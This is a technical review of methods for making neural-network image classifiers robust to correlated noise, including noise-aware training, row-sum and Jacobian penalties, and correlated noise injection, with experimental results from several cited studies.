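Training with independent noise penalises the weights equally in all directions. *The Matching Principle* (Rajput, 2026) shows this with a simple linear model. If training without a penalty would choose the weight vector v, then adding a penalty λwᵀΣ′w on the weights w makes it choose (I + 2λΣ′)⁻¹v instead, where Σ′ is the noise covariance that training assumes. When Σ′ = cI, every component of v is multiplied by 1/(1 + 2λc), whether or not the noise the classifier meets in use has any variance in that direction.

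In ordinary regression, adding independent noise to the training images can shrink the wrong weights most. If the images have variance s along a pattern, noise of variance σ² multiplies the weight on that pattern by s/(s + σ²). Images vary most along coarse patterns, so the weights on those patterns shrink least, even though smooth noise is strongest there.

Adding more independent noise is a poor remedy. On a 28 × 28 image, a common offset has 784 times as much variance along the uniform grey pattern as independent noise with the same σ. To penalise that pattern as heavily as a common offset with σ = 0.2 does, independent noise would need σ = 5.6, which would hide the digit completely.

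### Correct, independent and wrong noise directions

Independent noise has the advantage of covering every direction. Training on a pure common offset, by contrast, would protect only against changes in brightness. Rajput proves that if Σ′ leaves out a direction in which the actual noise varies, increasing λ cannot remove the resulting error in the linear model. He therefore recommends penalising all directions equally unless the noise is well known. Adding a little independent noise to the samples ensures that no direction is left out.

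Rajput tested these ideas with noise confined to 16 known directions. The table gives percentage accuracy on noisy images, averaged over five runs. In the rows marked "removal", Rajput suppressed the chosen directions outright. The last row uses a training penalty on the network's sensitivity, which is closer to noise-aware training.

| Test | No protection | All directions equally | Correct directions | Wrong directions |
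|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, removal | 81.2 | 92.8 | 97.0 | 88.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, removal | 39.9 | 65.5 | 75.8 | 44.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, penalty | 44.0 | 61.6 | 64.6 | 61.8 |

With removal, choosing the correct directions clearly helped. With the penalty, it added only 3 percentage points over treating all directions equally, which is within the variation between runs, and even the wrong directions helped almost as much. A moderate penalty evidently made the network more stable in general. Experiments with real correlated noise are therefore needed to determine whether the exact shape of Σ matters in practice.

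### Holograms with real noise

Terbe and colleagues ran such an experiment with their holograms of water samples. The task was to distinguish nematodes, rotifers, worm-like residue, small particles and debris. They had about 1,000 clean images of each class, but so few noisy images of worms that they kept the noisy ones for testing. They built the noise model from only 70 noisy images of small particles, after cutting out the particles.

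The noise in the real and imaginary parts of each hologram was almost uncorrelated, so the researchers generated it separately for each part. They multiplied the Fourier transform of independent noise by the Fourier transform of their fitted exponential curve, then took the inverse transform of the product. During training, they added the resulting noise to each clean image with a probability of 50%.

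They trained three networks of the same design, one without added noise, one with independent noise and one with correlated noise. The table gives results in per cent. The last column is the mean of the five class accuracies, so each class counts equally.

| Noise in training | Clean images | Real noisy images | Real noisy images, average over classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1 | 47 | 42 |
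| Independent | 92.8 | 26 | 37 |
| Correlated | 93.5 | 71 | 60 |

Training with independent noise thus made the network perform worse on real noisy images than training without noise. Much of the loss came from the small-particle class, which made up almost half of the noisy test images, because this network misclassified every small particle. However, it recognised nematodes better than the network trained without noise.

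Clean images of worm-like residue happened to have noisier backgrounds than the other classes, and the network trained without added noise apparently learned to use background noise as a sign of that class. It then mislabelled many noisy images as worm-like residue. Adding realistic noise to half of the images in every class removed this clue. Part of the gain may be specific to this dataset, because MNIST digits do not have a different background for each class.

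Some details of the noise remain uncertain. Obtaining the fitted correlation requires multiplying by the square root of the transformed curve, as Vashistha and colleagues did. The published recipe, taken literally, multiplies by the transformed curve itself, which makes the noise too smooth, with a correlation length about 2.5 times the intended one. The paper also gives the noise's standard deviation as 0.07 in one place and about 0.7 in another, and it does not report whether the independent and correlated training noise had the same variance. The study trained only one network per condition, so it does not measure how much the results vary between training runs.

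Even so, the gap between 26% and 71% is large, and the test used real noise that was not in either network's training data. This is good evidence that the wrong kind of noise can do harm. If the software followed the recipe literally, the result also suggests that a rough model of Σ can be useful.

### Training with noise in the hidden layer

Noise-aware training can work especially well when a network is able to cancel the noise. Kolesnikov and Semenova (April 2025) give an example in *Internal noise in hardware deep and recurrent neural networks helps with learning*. Their MNIST images were clean, and the noise entered a hidden layer of 20 neurons, after the S-shaped activation function and before the weights into the ten outputs.

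The researchers compared additive and multiplicative noise, each either independent for every neuron or the same for all 20. They trained networks without noise and at intensities D of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, then tested each network over a range of intensities. The noise has a variance of 2D, so the standard deviations in training were 0.14, 0.45 and 1.0, while the activations lie between 0 and 1.

Training with noise made the largest difference for additive common noise. The network trained without noise lost much of its accuracy when tested with this noise, while the networks trained with it were almost unaffected, even when the test noise was stronger than the training noise. Training noise at D = 0.01 and 0.1 also sped up learning and slightly raised the final training accuracy. At D = 0.5, the network learned much more slowly but still reached a higher accuracy than without noise.

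The weights into the outputs explain why the protection extends to stronger noise. If the weights into each of the ten outputs have the same sum, a common offset of any size leaves the predicted digit unchanged. Making the sums equal imposes only nine conditions on 200 weights, so the network can meet them and still classify digits well.

The network cannot cancel independent noise in this way. At D = 0.5, training with additive independent noise reached only about 35% accuracy, which rose to about 60% when the researchers reduced the noise for testing. Training at D = 0.1 was a better compromise because that network reached close to 90% without noise, about the same as the network trained on clean activations, and was the most accurate of the four as the noise increased. With multiplicative independent noise at D = 0.5, accuracy was about 65% in training and rose to about 80% with less noise.

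Strong multiplicative common noise (D = 0.5) slowed learning and greatly reduced the final training accuracy, and the network trained with it did slightly worse than the others in testing. Lower intensities had little effect. The likely reason is that the factor scaling the activations is sometimes negative. The network as described has no constant terms in its final layer, so a positive factor is harmless, but a negative one reverses the order of the ten scores. The factor is negative in about 16% of draws at D = 0.5, in 1.3% at D = 0.1 and practically never at D = 0.01. No choice of final-layer weights can prevent the reversal, so training cannot correct for it.

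Pixel noise is harder to cancel. An offset shared by all pixels would cancel if the weights into each of the 20 hidden neurons summed to zero, but this experiment did not test whether training produces such weights.

### Very heavy noise and the average image

Under very heavy noise, the networks of Tahmassebpur and colleagues acted much like a rule that picks the class with the most similar average image. The researchers derived this rule for infinitely wide networks. After shifting and scaling each clean image so that its pixels have mean 0 and variance 1, such a network chooses the class i with the largest value of

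xᵀ(x̄ᵢ − x̄),

where x̄ᵢ is the average clean image of class i and x̄ is the average over all classes.

The derivation starts from training images that consist of noise alone. Such images are interchangeable, so the network's output favors no class. If a small fraction 1 − p of the original image remains, its leading effect is to make the output depend on how closely the test image resembles each training image. When the network combines these resemblances, the noise in different training images largely averages out, leaving the average image of each class. The signal-to-noise ratio of the outputs grows as (1 − p)²dN/C, where N is the number of training images and C here is the number of classes. Keeping this ratio constant when 1 − p is halved therefore requires four times as many training images.

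The team tested the rule on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and KMNIST, using networks with 2,048 neurons per layer and 4,000 training images. The rule predicted the networks' outputs well when p was above roughly 0.9, but the outputs began to deviate from it at lower p. The experiments corrupted images either by replacing pixels with random values or by dimming the image and adding Gaussian noise. In both cases, the noise was independent from pixel to pixel. The test images for this comparison were clean.

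The rule may not hold for correlated noise, because its derivation assumes that the noise patterns in different training images hardly resemble each other. The overlap of two patterns measures their resemblance and is the sum of the products of their corresponding pixel values, divided by dσ². On a 28 × 28 image, the overlap is typically about 0.04 for independent noise, 0.13 for smooth noise with ℓ = 3 and 1 for a common offset, so the assumption becomes less accurate as the correlation length grows.

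The rule is also not generally the best one for test images with correlated noise. Between two classes, it amounts to template matching with Δ, the difference between the class averages. Consider the weights (C + Σ)⁻¹Δ, where C is again the covariance of the clean images and Σ is the covariance of the noise. Heavy independent noise makes Σ a large multiple of the identity matrix, so the weights approach a multiple of Δ. With heavy correlated noise, they approach Σ⁻¹Δ, which puts less weight on the noisiest patterns. A network trained on heavy independent noise may therefore perform well on clean digits but poorly on digits with smooth noise of the same variance.

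### Signs of failure

Noise-aware training can reduce clean accuracy even when Σ is exactly right, because the best weights for handling variation among clean images may differ from the best weights for handling the noise. Suppose Δ = (1, 0), and clean images within a class vary with a standard deviation of 0.25 per pixel and a correlation of −0.8, while the noise has a correlation of +0.8. The table gives the error rates of the best linear classifier for each training condition.

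| Noise in training | Weights | Error, clean images | Error, σ = 0.25 | Error, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0.8) | 0.04% | 13.5% | 28.2% |
| σ = 0.25 | (1, 0) | 2.3% | 7.9% | 18.6% |
| σ = 0.5 | (1, −0.48) | 7.9% | 10.1% | 15.4% |

Each classifier performs best at the noise strength it was trained for. A linear classifier cannot avoid this trade-off because it uses the same weights at every noise strength. A neural network can do better if it responds differently to clean and noisy images, so a large drop in accuracy on clean images is a reason to add more of them to the training set or try a larger network.

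Testing only at the trained strength would hide such problems, so the test should run from σ = 0 to well above the expected strength. Accuracy should fall gradually as σ increases. If it peaks at the trained strength and is lower under weaker noise, the network has come to depend on the noise, and the natural remedy is to draw σ from a range during training. Kolesnikov and Semenova observed nearly constant accuracy, but theirs is a special case because their networks could cancel the common offset exactly.

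A wrong Σ is harder to detect, because a network can do well on synthetic noise from the same faulty model that supplied its training noise. A good check is to keep some real noise recordings out of both the noise model and the training set, add them to clean test images, and compare the network's accuracy on those images with its accuracy under synthetic noise. If accuracy is much lower with the recordings, the noise model is missing something important. This check misses noise that depends on scene brightness, so a few labelled images with real noise, like those of Terbe and colleagues, make a better test.

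It also helps to draw the correlation length ℓ, as well as σ, from a range during training. If accuracy drops sharply when the correlation length of the test noise changes from 3 to 5 pixels, even a small error in estimating ℓ could greatly reduce accuracy. Training on a range of lengths makes the network less dependent on one estimate, though it usually lowers accuracy slightly when that estimate is correct.

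## Penalising weights and gradients

Noise-aware training relies on the optimiser to find weights that withstand the noise. When the properties of such weights are already known from a calculation, one can instead add a penalty to the loss that pushes the network towards them, and train on clean images alone.

### Row sums and common-offset noise

Let aⱼ be the activations of one layer, wᵢⱼ the weight from neuron j to neuron i in the next layer, and bᵢ a constant. If each activation carries noise nⱼ, the total that enters neuron i's activation function is

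zᵢ = ∑ⱼ wᵢⱼaⱼ + bᵢ + ∑ⱼ wᵢⱼnⱼ.

Under common-offset noise, every nⱼ has the same value n, and the last term becomes n∑ⱼwᵢⱼ. It vanishes for any n if the weights into the neuron sum to zero. These weights form one row of the layer's weight matrix, so Duque and colleagues trained their network with the loss

L + ∑ₗ λₗ ∑ᵢ |∑ⱼ wᵢⱼ⁽ˡ⁾|,

where L is the usual loss, l numbers the weight matrices from the input onwards, and λₗ sets the strength of the penalty on matrix l. The sum over l starts at 2, which leaves out the weights on the pixels.

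The absolute value has the same slope however small the row sum is, so the penalty keeps moving the sum towards zero at full strength until it is practically there. If the sum were squared instead, the effect would weaken as the sum shrank. The penalty changes all weights in a row by the same amount, which preserves the differences between them. In Duque and colleagues' network, it imposes one condition for each of the 300 neurons in the second hidden layer and one for each output, for a total of 310 conditions on 93,000 weights.

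In the output layer, equal row sums would be enough to protect the predicted digit. Requiring the sums to be zero doesn't restrict the predictions further, because subtracting the same number from every output weight changes all ten scores equally. In the hidden layer, however, zero sums prevent a neuron from responding to the average activation of the previous layer.

Semenova and Brunner's ghost neurons cancel the same offset after training, but each one adds independent noise. A ghost neuron with weight −∑ⱼwᵢⱼ adds σ²(∑ⱼwᵢⱼ)² to the variance, where σ² is the variance of the independent noise. A network with zero row sums needs no ghost neurons, so it avoids this added variance.

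Another option is to pass the offset through unchanged. *Offset equivariant networks and their applications* (2022) shows that a weighted sum does this if and only if its weights add up to 1, and that a chain of offset-preserving layers also preserves the offset. In a classifier built this way, all ten scores would shift by the same amount. However, an S-shaped activation function breaks the chain, because adding n to its input doesn't add n to its output.

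### Saturation against independent noise

Independent noise doesn't cancel in this way. The noise term ∑ⱼwᵢⱼnⱼ then has variance σ²∑ⱼwᵢⱼ², which is zero only if all the weights are zero. (Duque and colleagues' derivation gives this variance as σ², which omits the sum of squared weights. With 300 weights of typical size 0.1, the correct value is three times as large.)

Their remedy is to stop the noise at the next activation function f. A neuron with a large positive or negative z is saturated, meaning that f is nearly flat there and the output stays close to 1 or 0 even if z fluctuates. The loss becomes

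L + λ₁ ∑ᵢ f′(zᵢ⁽²⁾) + λ₂ ∑ᵢⱼ (wᵢⱼ⁽²⁾)² + λ₃ ∑ᵢⱼ (wᵢⱼ⁽³⁾)².

The term with λ₁ penalises steep slopes in the second hidden layer. The other two terms shrink the weights that feed into that layer and into the outputs.

Without the penalty on the hidden weights, the network reached saturation by enlarging those weights, which also amplified the noise. For example, a neuron with z = 6 and a noise standard deviation of 2 crosses zero 0.13% of the time. Doubling its weights and constant gives z = 12 and a standard deviation of 4, so it crosses zero just as often.

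Noise added after the second hidden layer's activation function passes directly to the outputs. Duque and colleagues argue that smaller output weights reduce this noise without losing information, provided that the neurons are saturated. But shrinking all output weights equally reduces the margin as much as the noise, so this can't be the whole explanation. Saturation probably helps more, since it makes the signal as large as possible while the noise stays the same.

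Suppose 100 neurons have activations that differ by s between two digits, their output weights all have the same size, and the noise has σ = 1. With the threshold halfway between the two digits, the margin is 5s times the standard deviation of the score noise. The flip rate is 16% if s = 0.2 and less than one in a million if s = 1, whatever the size of the weights. If the other 200 neurons had output weights of the same size but carried no signal, the flip rate at s = 1 would rise to about 0.2%. A weight penalty helps by removing these weights.

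Saturation is a much stricter requirement than a zero row sum, because it pushes every neuron in the layer towards 0 or 1 on every image and so discards intermediate values. Saturated neurons are also harder to train, since the small slope that blocks noise also weakens the training signal.

*DREG* (2026) describes a similar penalty that combines each neuron's slope with the length of its row of weights. Their product, multiplied by σ, is approximately the standard deviation of the noise in the neuron's output, so a small slope can compensate for large weights, or the reverse.

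### Results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

Duque and colleagues found that the row-sum penalty left no visible loss of accuracy under common-offset noise on either dataset, at any strength they tested. The table gives their results for independent noise with a variance of 1.0, so its standard deviation equals the whole range of the activations.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Drop under independent noise |
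|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 98.06% | 41.52% |
| MNIST | Saturation and weight penalties | 95.62% | 4.77% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Standard | 87.78% | 53.86% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Saturation and weight penalties | 85.37% | 7.22% |

On MNIST, the penalised network was still about 91% accurate under this noise, compared with about 57% for the standard one. The penalties reduced clean accuracy by about 2.4 percentage points on both datasets, so they are worthwhile only if the noise would otherwise lower accuracy by more than that. Duque and colleagues considered the row-sum condition mild enough for the network to meet without a loss in overall performance.

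Like the penalties, noise-aware training lowered clean accuracy and moved neurons towards saturation, though the penalties moved them further. This supports the explanation of why such networks withstand independent noise, but doesn't separate the effect of saturation from that of smaller weights.

The main practical difficulty was choosing the penalty strengths, which the researchers did by trial and error. Trying every combination of five values for each of the three strengths in the saturation loss would take 125 training runs.

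### Extending the row-sum penalty to the pixels

Because the noise in these experiments entered only after the activation functions, the penalty did not cover the input weights, and their row means stayed away from zero. The trained network therefore has no particular protection against an offset in the pixels. For pixel noise, the sum over l must start at 1 to include the input weights. The later layers then need no penalty, since zero row sums in the first layer already stop the offset.

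This extension is inferred from the formula, and Duque and colleagues did not test it. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) reports the closest test, using Bayesian neural networks. These average the predictions of many networks, drawn at random according to how well they fit the data and a prior, which is an initial assumption about the weights. One of the paper's priors favours first-layer filters whose weights sum to nearly zero. It puts a Laplace distribution on the sum, so its negative logarithm increases in proportion to the sum's absolute value, as the row-sum penalty does.

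They tested this prior on MNIST-C, a collection of corrupted MNIST test images. Its brightness and fog corruptions raise the average pixel value by 1.44 and 0.89 standard deviations. In a convolutional network, such a shift can push a filter's output below zero everywhere. The usual activation function, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, so the filter then provides no information.

The prior greatly improved the convolutional network's accuracy on brightness and fog but not on Gaussian noise. In a fully connected network, it helped only on brightness and fog. One would expect this pattern from a penalty that targets a uniform shift.

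The gains may be smaller in ordinary networks, because ordinary training with a weight penalty drives weights that don't affect the training images towards zero, whereas Bayesian networks keep random values for them. But an ordinary fully connected network in the same study was only 50.6% accurate on the brightness corruption, so it could still improve a lot. Both corruptions also brighten every image, whereas common-offset noise darkens an image as often as it brightens it.

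In MNIST, many pixels near the edge are black in every training image, so changing their weights has no effect on clean accuracy. A fully connected network can reduce the penalty by adjusting only those weights to bring a row sum to zero, and it then uses the edge as a reference for the offset. If the other weights sum to 7.84, as in the earlier worked example, spreading the correction over 100 edge pixels adds roughly 30% to the variance under independent noise. The correction also fails for negative offsets if software clips the pixels, because the edge then stays black.

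Convolutional networks usually pad the image with zeros, which don't share the offset, so a zero-sum filter that overlaps the padding no longer cancels the offset. With 5 × 5 filters and two pixels of padding on each side, this affects 208 of the 784 filter positions on an MNIST image.

One can also impose the condition exactly. *On sparse connectivity, adversarial robustness, and a novel model* (2020) describes zero-sum filters for CIFAR images, learned from image patches after subtracting each patch's mean lightness.

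### A brightness ramp passes a zero-sum filter

A filter with weights (−1, 0, 1) on three neighbouring pixels cancels a common offset (n, n, n), because −n + 0 + n = 0. But a ramp (−n, 0, n), which darkens one side and brightens the other, gives n + 0 + n = 2n. If n has variance σ², the ramp produces an output variance of 4σ², while independent noise of the same variance in the two outer pixels produces only 2σ². The ramp is therefore worse than independent noise, even though the filter's weights sum to zero.

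The weights (1, −2, 1) cancel both the offset and the ramp, but they respond to noise that brightens the outer pixels and darkens the middle one. Each further condition cancels one more noise pattern, and after three conditions the only three-pixel filter left has all its weights equal to zero.

Smooth noise is a mixture of many such patterns. If a row of 28 pixels has weights that are all 1, noise with a correlation length of 3 pixels gives the output 5.4 times the variance that independent noise would. Changing the weights in the left half to −1 makes the row sum zero, but the variance is still 4.2 times that under independent noise. A row-sum penalty is therefore a poor defence against smooth noise when neighbouring weights are similar.

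### Weighting the gradients by the noise covariance

A more general penalty weights each pattern by its variance in the noise. Let J be the matrix of input gradients, with one row per class and one column per pixel. Small noise n changes the list of scores by approximately Jn. The covariance matrix of these changes is JΣJᵀ, and its trace, the sum of its diagonal cells, is the total variance of the scores. This gives the loss

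L + (λ/2) Tr(JΣJᵀ).

Both simpler penalties follow from this formula:

- For independent noise, Σ is σ² times the identity matrix, and the trace is σ² times the sum of all squared entries of J. This is the Jacobian penalty.
- For common-offset noise, the trace is σ² times the sum of the squared row sums of J. This is a row-sum penalty on the whole network instead of on one layer, with squares in place of absolute values.

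The trace is also directly linked to noise-aware training, because Bishop's expansion gives nearly the same term when a network with squared loss fits its training data. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) derives the version for independent noise added at every layer. This version penalises the gradients with respect to each layer's activations.

The trace is slightly too strict for a classifier because it also penalises noise that shifts all ten scores by the same amount. Subtracting the average row of J from every row before computing the trace removes this penalty.

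When Σ is known, penalising all directions equally can waste much of the penalty on directions with little noise. For two neighbouring pixels whose noise has a correlation of 0.8, the sum and difference patterns, each scaled to length 1, have variances of 1.8σ² and 0.2σ². In the linear model from Rajput's work, a penalty λwᵀΣ′w divides the weight on each pattern by 1 + 2λv, where v is the pattern's variance under Σ′. The table uses 2λσ² = 1 and assumes that the unpenalised weights and the class difference are both 1 on each pattern. Separability is the squared signal-to-noise ratio, as before.

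| Penalty | Weight on the sum | Weight on the difference | Score variance | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2.00σ² | 2.0/σ² |
| Equal in all directions | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50σ² | 2.0/σ² |
| Weighted by Σ | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.37σ² | 3.8/σ² |

The equal penalty cuts the score variance to a quarter but also halves the signal, so the signal-to-noise ratio doesn't change. The weighted penalty removes more noise and keeps more signal.

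The choice of directions to penalise can matter a lot. A second prior from Izmailov and colleagues keeps first-layer weights small along patterns that hardly vary in the training images. In the convolutional MNIST network, it raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3% but did little for brightness or fog, where the filter-sum prior had helped. Because it is based on the covariance of the images, not the noise, it would probably do little against smooth noise, which is strongest along coarse patterns that also vary a lot in clean images.

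However, knowing Σ may help only a little in practice. It gave the penalty only a small benefit in Rajput's Fashion-MNIST test, although that test does not show how the weighted penalty would perform on smooth noise.

### Computing and testing the Jacobian penalty

Computing J exactly takes one backward pass through the network per class, which is slow for a dataset with 1,000 classes. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, replaced these passes with a random estimate:

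1. For each image, draw a random direction v of length 1 in the space of the C class scores.
2. Compute the gradient h of vᵀf(x) with respect to the pixels, where f(x) is the list of scores. This takes one backward pass.
3. Use C‖h‖² as the estimate of the sum of squared entries of J.
4. Average over the batch of images, multiply by λ/2 and add the result to the loss.

The estimate is correct on average. For ten classes, the standard error of a single estimate can reach 122% of the true value, but averaging over a batch of 100 images reduces this to about 12%. In experiments on MNIST, using one random direction per image gave nearly the same accuracy and gradients as the exact calculation. Training took about 1.3 times as long as usual, and about twice as long for a larger network on CIFAR-10.

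Replacing ‖h‖² with hᵀΣh in step 3 gives the penalty weighted by the noise covariance and adds almost no computation for images the size of MNIST digits. If noise recordings are available but an estimate of Σ is not, one can average (hᵀn)² over the recordings instead.

Hoffman and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on clean MNIST images and compared the Jacobian penalty with weight decay, which penalises squared weights, and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. The table gives averages over five runs. The gradient size is the square root of the sum of squared entries of J.

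| Training | Clean accuracy | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 98.9% | 32.9 |
| Weight decay | 99.2% | 4.6 |
| Dropout | 98.6% | 21.5 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0% | 1.1 |

They then added independent Gaussian noise to the test images and clipped the results to the range from 0 to 1. The network with the Jacobian penalty kept its accuracy better than the other three. The comparison somewhat favours that penalty, because the researchers chose its strength, λ = 0.01, partly based on how well the network performed under this kind of noise, whereas weight decay and dropout had standard settings.

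The thirtyfold reduction in gradient size also overstates the gain in robustness. Dividing all scores by 30 would shrink the gradients just as much, but it would shrink the margins too, so every flip rate would stay the same. The distance to the decision boundary is a better measure. Hoffman and colleagues found that, in networks that already had weight decay and dropout, they could typically double the change needed to fool the network without losing much clean accuracy.

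The results were less favourable on photographs. With the same λ, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 76.8% to 75.4%, although the network withstood independent noise better. On ImageNet, the penalty brought no visible improvement under independent noise in a single run for each strength. Hoffman and colleagues suggested that the network may already have been robust to such noise. They did not test correlated noise on any dataset.

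### Penalties compared with noise-aware training

Noise-aware training estimates the average loss from random samples, but a good formula could replace the sampling. In *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks*, Alfadly, Bibi and Ghanem (2019) calculated the average output of each first-layer neuron under Gaussian noise and passed these averages through the rest of the network. They then added the resulting loss to the usual one. This method needs one extra pass through the network and no noisy images.

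On MNIST, their method made a network as robust to independent noise as training with 21 noisy copies of each image did, without lowering accuracy on clean images. But training on that many copies takes a lot of computation. Drawing fresh noise each time an image comes up, as recommended earlier, adds no images to the training set.

The method also uses only the average output and ignores its spread. For a linear classifier, noise with mean zero leaves the average scores unchanged, so the extra loss would not reduce the flip rate. The formula for the first layer allows any Σ, but Alfadly and colleagues used it only for independent noise.

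The table compares the main options for pixel noise.

| Method | Knowledge required | Extra computation | Settings to tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row-sum penalty on the first layer | That the noise is a common offset | Negligible | One strength |
| Jacobian penalty | None about correlation | About 1.3 to 2 times the training time | One strength |
| Penalty weighted by Σ | Σ or noise recordings | Similar to the Jacobian penalty | One strength |
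| Noise-aware training | Noise recordings or a noise model | Little, with fresh noise for each image | Noise strength and share of noisy images |

The row-sum penalty is the only method in the table that doesn't require knowing the strength of the noise, since a zero sum cancels an offset of any size. For the gradient penalties, the best λ depends on both σ and the scale of the pixel values. A λ that suits images scaled from 0 to 1 is wrong for the same images scaled from 0 to 255.

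Noise-aware training works better than the gradient penalties when the noise is strong, because the penalties measure sensitivity only at the clean images and because noisy training images include the effects of clipping. It is therefore the better starting point for someone who has noise recordings. The weighted penalty is mainly worth trying when the noise is weak or when training on noisy images reduces clean accuracy too much.

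## Adding correlated noise inside the network during training

Researchers also add correlated noise to a network's activations or weights during training to protect it against problems other than correlated noise, such as partly hidden objects, rotated images or adversarial attacks. They choose the covariance matrix as part of the design, and it need not resemble any noise that occurs in use. In Kolesnikov and Semenova's hidden-layer training, by contrast, the noise imitated that of the hardware.

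### Sampling noise without losing the gradients

Training needs to know how the loss would change with each adjustable number in the network. A random draw seems to interrupt this calculation, because a random number has no slope. The usual solution keeps the randomness separate from the covariance. To add noise to a layer's activations a, the software draws a list ε of independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1, multiplies it by a triangular matrix L for which LLᵀ = Σ, and passes on

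h = a + Lε.

If the noise in two neurons has variance 1 and correlation 0.8, the rows of L are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The first neuron receives ε₁ and the second receives 0.8ε₁ + 0.6ε₂, which has variance 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Once drawn, ε is constant, so h depends smoothly on a and L. The derivative of hᵢ with respect to aᵢ is 1, and with respect to Lᵢⱼ it is εⱼ. Training can therefore adjust the weights that produce a and, if desired, the covariance.

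If the covariance is learned on clean images, training can shrink the noise. As in noise-aware training, the noise adds roughly ½ Tr(HΣ) to the average loss, but H now holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the activations. Where the curvature is positive, shrinking the noise lowers this term. *Parametric Noise Injection* (2018) describes this problem for independent noise, whose learned strength usually fell almost to zero unless training also included adversarial examples. A designer must therefore fix the covariance in advance or train the network in a way that keeps the noise from shrinking.

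### Correlations modelled on the visual cortex

Dutta, Tripp and Taylor (2018), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Regularized by Correlated Noise*, took their covariance from neuroscience. In the visual cortex, the random fluctuations of two neurons are more strongly correlated if the neurons are close together and have similar selectivity, meaning that they respond to similar patterns. The researchers gave two artificial neurons in the same layer a correlation of

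max(0.225 − 0.0043r, 0) · exp((s − 1)/1.87) + 0.09,

using the values plotted in the paper. Here r is the distance between the neurons' positions, and s, which runs from −1 to 1, is the similarity of their filters. Adjacent neurons with the same filter have a correlation of 0.31. No pair has a correlation below 0.09, so if all the noise variances are equal, averaging over any number of neurons leaves at least 9% of the variance.

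The team added this noise to the first layer of a convolutional network for CIFAR-10. They had to cut that layer from 96 filters to 10 because, even with 10, the correlation matrix for its 32 × 32 × 10 neurons has about 105 million entries. Besides Gaussian noise, they tried Poisson noise, which replaces each activation with a random whole number drawn from a distribution whose mean is that activation. This random draw has no useful derivative, so they used the mean instead when calculating gradients.

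For comparison, they trained a network without noise and others with independent Gaussian or Poisson noise. None of the training images had hidden parts, but the test images included versions with six kinds of occlusion, such as bars or a covered half. They tested each kind with and without dropout, and a network with correlated noise was the most accurate in 10 of the 12 cases. Two of the six networks in each comparison had correlated noise, so by chance one of them would be the most accurate in about four cases.

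Dutta (2019) repeated the experiment in *Correlated Noise in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, with 350 passes through the training data instead of 100 and some other changes to the training. The table compares the two studies' accuracy, in per cent, for networks without dropout. The noise in both noise columns is Gaussian, and the strength of the independent noise is tied to the activations.

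| Test images | 2018, no noise | 2018, independent | 2018, correlated | 2019, no noise | 2019, independent | 2019, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.5 | 75.9 | 80.8 | 83.6 | 80.7 | 82.5 |
| Centre covered | 62.1 | 63.3 | 69.1 | 64.0 | 63.1 | 65.0 |
| Checkerboard | 46.8 | 49.6 | 58.1 | 54.1 | 69.7 | 75.7 |
| Horizontal bars | 35.7 | 41.3 | 51.5 | 23.2 | 26.4 | 28.5 |
| Vertical bars | 34.8 | 35.1 | 40.6 | 20.9 | 20.8 | 21.8 |
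| Horizontal half | 41.1 | 40.6 | 47.4 | 49.2 | 42.5 | 48.9 |
| Vertical half | 40.3 | 37.2 | 41.6 | 40.3 | 35.7 | 45.0 |

Correlated noise again performed best in 10 of 12 occlusion cases, counting one tie. However, the gain on clean images disappeared, and most of the gains over the network without noise shrank. Part of the 2018 advantage may therefore have come from the short training. Neither study gives the strength of the correlated Gaussian noise, so the correlated and independent noise may not have had the same variance.

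Dutta also tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C, where correlated noise was best in 29 of 38 cases. Without dropout, switching from independent to correlated Gaussian noise raised accuracy from 55.0% to 63.4% on low-contrast images and from 67.7% to 73.5% on foggy ones. On images with Gaussian pixel noise, the change made almost no difference (75.6% against 76.1%), although both networks did much better than the one trained without noise (67.8%). Correlation in the hidden layer seemed to help mainly against coarse changes to the image.

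### Learned noise on the weights

In *Parametric Noise Injection*, adversarial training kept the learned noise from vanishing. Zheltonozhskii, Baskin and colleagues (2020), in *Colored Noise Injection for Training Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, extended that method to correlated noise, which they added mainly to the weights. They used the covariance

Σ = Λ + VVᵀ,

where Λ is diagonal and V has one row per weight and, in most of their experiments, five columns. To sample the noise, they drew one random number per weight and five shared ones, then computed √Λ ε₁ + Vε₂. For 1,000 weights, this covariance has 6,000 adjustable numbers, while an unrestricted one has 500,500. Both terms are differentiable, and the calculation never needs the full matrix.

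The attacks in the table changed each image in several small steps, each chosen to increase the loss. The figures are percentage accuracies averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset and network | Independent noise, clean | Independent noise, attacked | Correlated noise, clean | Correlated noise, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 82.8 | 46.1 | 78.5 | 48.8 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 84.6 | 53.3 | 84.4 | 55.8 |
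| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-4 | 54.0 | 23.7 | 53.7 | 25.0 |

The gains of 1.4 to 2.7 percentage points are several times the standard deviation between runs. On the smaller network, however, correlated noise lowered clean accuracy by more than 4 points. More columns in V did not always help, and Zheltonozhskii and colleagues suspected that too many made the noise model overly flexible.

On ResNet-20, correlated noise worked better when added to the weights than to the activations, which gave 45.5% accuracy under attack. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) found that independent noise worked better on the activations, so the best place to add noise may depend on the type of noise or on the network.

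The accuracy of the ResNet-20 network with correlated noise fell to about 33% under a longer attack. Zheltonozhskii and colleagues still argued that the noise made the network more robust rather than merely hiding the gradients an attacker needs, but later tests of similar defences give reason to doubt this.

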